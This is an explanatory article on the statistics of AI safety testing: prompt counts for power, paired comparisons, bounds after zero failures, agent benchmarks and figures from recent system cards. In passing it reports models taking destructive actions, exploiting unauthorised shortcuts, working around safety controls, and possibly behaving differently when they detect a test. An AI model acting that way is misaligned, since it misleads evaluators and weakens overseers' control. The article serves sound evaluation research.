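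| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% |

These figures are for a one-sided test, which needs 3,679 prompts per model for 80% power. A two-sided test needs 4,670.

Power here depends only on the number of prompts and the assumed rates, so the table doesn't rank the suites by quality. Two of them aren't designed to provoke harm. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe ones that check whether a model refuses too often, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The suites have more power when harms are more common. If the higher rate is 8%, half of them have adequate power to detect a halving of that rate.

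### How much the failures overlap

Kaur's calculation treats the two models' results as separate samples, but developers usually give both models the same prompts. In that case the paired formula applies, and the number of prompts needed depends on how often both models fail on the same prompt. The discordance rate is the sum of the two harm rates minus twice the share of prompts on which both models fail.

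| Safer model's failures that the other model shares | Discordance rate | Prompts needed | Expected discordant prompts | Share favouring the safer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.5% | 1,560 | 8 | 100% |
| Half | 1.0% | 3,130 | 31 | 75% |
| As many as chance predicts | 1.49% | 4,670 | 70 | 67% |

If the safer model fails only on prompts where the other model also fails, every discordant prompt favours it, and about eight discordant prompts are enough. Even the exact test, which needs at least six discordant prompts to reach significance, has about 79% power with 1,560 prompts in total. If the models fail independently, pairing does not reduce the number of prompts needed.

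Two versions of one model probably share more weaknesses than models from different developers, but this is a guess, and developers need to measure the overlap. A small pilot won't measure it well, because at these rates 520 prompts would produce about five failures from one model and two or three from the other. Harder prompts produce more failures and so a better estimate, but the overlap may be different on them. Without a good estimate, it is safer to plan for independent failures.

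For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the evaluation needs 15,700 to 47,100 prompts. The expected number of discordant prompts is still between 8 and 70, so the extra prompts are needed only to find them.

### When a model never fails

If a model's harm rate is p, it passes n independent prompts in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

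| Prompts without a failure | Upper bound on the harm rate | Chance of this result if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 78% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 59% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 12% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.005% |

One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n.

Two models that both pass all 520 prompts have no discordant items, so we can't rank them. We can still conclude that each has a harm rate below 0.57%, so their rates differ by less than 0.57 percentage points. The ratio between the rates has no such limit, and one model could still cause harm a hundred times as often as the other.

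Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should shift our beliefs. Passing 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely with a harm rate of 0.5% as with one of 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely with 0.05% as with 0.1%. The shift we need depends on the stakes. Suppose a regulator starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. To justify release, the clean result must then be 100 times as likely under the lower rate as under the higher one. This requires 915 clean prompts when comparing 0.5% with 1%, and about 92,000 when comparing 0.005% with 0.01%.

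Kaur adds that, at the 1% level, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed harm. Both results favour the lower harm rate. A model with a 1% harm rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so even one failure favours the lower rate by a factor of about seven.

These bounds apply only to prompts like the ones in the test. Kaur found that prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real user queries. Those queries represent ordinary use, so the test prompts could still be close to what people who intend harm would ask. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, and adding more similar prompts would not reveal this.

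### Three claims and their tests

"Model A is safe" can mean that A is safer than another model, that it is no less safe, or that its harm rate is below a fixed limit. Each claim needs its own test:

| Claim | Test | Assumed true rates | Prompts for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer than the other model | McNemar's test, two-sided | 0.5% and 1% | 3,130 to 4,670 |
| No less safe than the other model, within 0.5 points | Non-inferiority test | 1% for both | 2,470 to 4,900 |
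| Harm rate below 1% | Exact binomial test | 0.5% | About 2,000 |

The lower figure in each range assumes that the other model shares half of the safer model's failures (or that the models share half of their failures, if their failure rates are equal). The higher figure assumes that the two models fail independently.

The non-inferiority margin should be small compared with the current harm rate. Even the 0.5-point margin in the table would allow the harm rate to rise from 1% to 1.5%.

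Testing a failure rate against a fixed limit requires only one model. For a limit of 1%, the smallest such test uses 299 prompts and allows no failures, but a model with a true failure rate of 0.5% would pass it only 22% of the time. A test with 2,000 prompts allows up to 12 failures, and the same model would pass it 79% of the time.

A developer who tries many settings and keeps one that passes has to correct for the number of attempts. *C-SafeGen* (2026), a method for certifying systems that generate text under safety controls, does this by limiting the chance that any setting in the approved group exceeds the permitted risk.

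### What 45 pairs can detect

Tests of AI agents, which act through tools such as email, are often much smaller than sets of chat prompts. *SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents carry out authorised requests and refuse unauthorised ones. Each item is a pair of scenarios with the same request but a different source or set of permissions. The model must act in one and refuse in the other, so a model that refuses everything scores zero.

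The benchmark has three groups of 45 pairs. Within each group, the researchers compared the same model with and without information about who was asking and what they were allowed to do. The statistics are the same as for comparing two models. This is what they calculated for the exact test:

| Discordant pairs, out of 45 | Least uneven split that is significant | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
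| 5 or fewer | None | None |
| 6 | 6 to 0 | 12.4 points |
| 10 | 9 to 1 | 18.5 points |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 26.6 points |
| 30 | 21 to 9 | 33.3 points |
| 45 | 30 to 15 | 42.4 points |

The 12.4-point figure is too optimistic for planning because the number of discordant pairs isn't known before the test, and a true effect of that size would often produce fewer than six. When this uncertainty is included, 45 pairs give 80% power only for effects of about 17 points or more, even if every discordant pair goes in the same direction.

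That was enough to answer SudoBench's main question. Source labels and permission lists together raised the average pass rate from 5.8% to 49%. Of the 90 comparisons of pass rates, 63 were significant. Another 20 could not have been significant because they had five or fewer discordant pairs. Such comparisons, which Siu and colleagues call statistically uninformative, cannot show the direction of an effect but can still limit its size. In one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro had no discordant pairs, which limits the effect to about 6.5 percentage points in either direction.

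The test is far too small to compare models that rarely fail. With both kinds of information, four models refused 98% to 100% of the 135 unauthorised requests. Each failed at most three times, so no difference between their failure rates could be statistically significant. The same four models differed widely in usefulness, completing only 33% to 61% of the authorised requests.

### What recent system cards report

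Developers publish safety results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives margins of error for most of its rates. Converted to failure rates, its results for three models on harmful requests are:

| Model | Failures without a system prompt | Failures on claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% ± 0.73 | 0.47% ± 0.08 |
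| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% ± 0.16 | 1.46% ± 0.14 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% ± 0.21 | 0.46% ± 0.07 |

If the margins are 95% intervals and the results are independent, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 differ by 0.01 ± 0.11 points on claude.ai. This is good evidence that Fable 5.1 is not much less safe there, although the interval doesn't rule out about a quarter more failures. Compared with Opus 5, Fable 5.1 did worse without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) but better on claude.ai, and both differences are well outside the margins of error.

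The card gives no margin for results of exactly 0% or 100%, possibly because the usual formula gives a margin of zero for such results. In single-request child safety tests without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly 99.90% ± 0.15 of the time, while Opus 5 and Fable 5 scored 100%. If the ± 0.15 is an ordinary 95% interval for independent responses, it implies about 1,700 responses and two failures. A perfect score on a test of that size would still be consistent with a harm rate of up to 0.18%. Two failures against none therefore do not show that one model is safer.

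OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 95% intervals for a fixed set of adversarial prompts, but none for its table of harmful outcomes in simulated workplaces. Without a policy on when to ask for confirmation, GPT-6 Astra took destructive actions in 0.0% of cases, compared with 2.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rates for circumventing restrictions were 0.0% and 0.4%. If each model had 500 independent runs per category, GPT-5.6 Sol would have about 14 destructive failures to GPT-6 Astra's none, which is strong evidence of a difference, but only two failures to none for circumventing restrictions, which is very little evidence.

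Older cards often gave too little information to calculate an interval. In nine of them, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with both the exact number of failures and the exact number of trials.

### Harder prompts

Harder prompts make failures more common. If the two harm rates rose from 1% and 0.5% to 20% and 10%, about 200 prompts would be enough to detect the difference, even if failures were independent. OpenAI placed tempting but unauthorised shortcuts in very difficult cybersecurity tasks. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to exploit them 55.4% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI warns that Astra's zero rate is only limited evidence about other tasks.

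Difficult prompts, however, reflect real use less closely. OpenAI states that error rates on its difficult prompts do not represent average traffic, and the model that performs better on them may not perform better on ordinary prompts. A developer can use difficult prompts to compare models and a separate representative sample to estimate the harm rate. OpenAI's system card for the earlier GPT-5.4 Thinking included a benchmark of representative prompts.

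The choice of prompts can also favour the newer model. OpenAI built some of its tests around cases that its existing models handled poorly. A new model with different weaknesses would look safer on those cases even if it failed just as often elsewhere. As with benchmark items, choosing prompts that a third model failed on would be fairer.

In a testing campaign, human testers can adapt each prompt to the model's last answer. Kaur points out that the whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it includes. Suppose a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones. If it fails, the odds shift towards safety by a factor of nine. A fixed test would need about 4,400 prompts, all without a harmful response, to favour a 0.05% harm rate over 0.1% as strongly. If the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptably safe models, its failure shifts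 the odds by a factor of only 1.5. A high success rate against unsafe models is therefore not enough to make a campaign informative.

### Repeated attempts

Trying each prompt several times reduces the number of prompts we need if a model's failures are partly random. Suppose two models fail on 1% and 0.5% of attempts, with the same chance on every prompt. With 15 attempts per prompt, they fail at least once on 14% and 7.2% of prompts. We then need to write about 320 prompts instead of 4,670, but each model still makes about 4,850 attempts. If some prompts always cause a failure and the rest never do, repeating them does not reduce the number we need.

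The share of prompts with at least one failure describes the risk from a persistent user. The security company Gray Swan estimated that attackers with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. We need the average failure rate per response to estimate how often ordinary users would see harmful answers.

A report should state whether it counts prompts or responses. Anthropic's card for Claude 2 reported four failures among 328 prompts, with five responses to each. Kaur notes that this gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the failure rate per prompt, but that the harm rate per response can't be calculated from these figures.

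Repeating scenarios can also make a clean result look stronger than it is. Anthropic's test of influence operations has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. If a model passed all 160 conversations and they were independent, the upper bound on its harm rate would be about 1.9%. If the ten conversations in each scenario always had the same outcome, the bound would be 17%.

### Counting milder failures

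Counting mild failures as well as serious ones gives us more events to compare. If mild failures are ten times as common as serious ones, detecting a halving in their rate takes about a tenth as many prompts. The result applies to serious harm only if mild failures predict it. Kaur compares this with medicine, where a substitute measure like a blood test is useful only if it predicts the outcome that matters.

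Anthropic grades its single-request test conservatively to reveal more kinds of failure. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5, and most of the shortfall came from questions about illegal substances. Many of the responses graded as failures discouraged drug use but included too much procedural detail. The shortfall is real under this grading, but it may not mean more serious harm. Reporting each level of severity separately would show whether it does.

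### Weighting risky prompts

As with hard benchmark items, we can include extra risky requests and weight the results to match real use. Suppose that 1% of real requests are risky, and a model fails on 9% of those and 0.01% of the others. Its overall harm rate is about 0.1%. A random sample of 2,000 requests would contain about two failures, and the standard error would be 0.07 points. With 450 risky requests and 1,550 ordinary ones, weighted at 1% and 99%, the standard error falls to 0.029 points, about the same as with 12,000 random requests.

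Even if none of the 1,550 ordinary requests fails, their harm rate could be as high as 0.19%, almost twice the overall rate we wanted to measure. The estimate also depends on the weights. If risky requests made up 2% of real use instead of 1%, the true harm rate would be nearly twice our estimate.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies a related idea to a model's answers. Ordinary sampling rarely produces a harmful answer from a well-trained model, so the lower bound on the probability of harm is usually zero. The method guides generation towards harmful answers and obtains a higher lower bound that is still valid. This bound can prove that a model is riskier than it looked, but not that it is safe.

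### Pooling results

Combining tests tightens the bound on the average harm rate, but not on the rate for each kind of harm. If a model passes five sets of 520 independent prompts, each on a different kind of harm, the upper bound on its average harm rate is about 0.12%, but the bound for any one kind is still 0.57%. A pooled rate can therefore hide a serious problem in one area. Siu and colleagues also warn against counting the same scenarios as new ones when pooling results across models, because this makes the p-value too small.

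Records of real tasks provide larger samples. OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found about 53% fewer flags for more serious misbehaviour than for GPT-5.6 Sol. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of flags. If eight tasks were flagged only for Astra and 17 only for Sol, the mid-p value would be about 0.08. With 80 and 170, the evidence of a difference would be very strong. OpenAI considers the simulation more informative about risk inside the company than about public use.

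Monitoring after deployment can detect failures that occur at still lower rates. During internal use, Anthropic detected Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. A test would need about 30,000 independent prompts without a failure to establish a rate that low. But monitoring counts only the failures it detects, and some harm may occur before it detects them.
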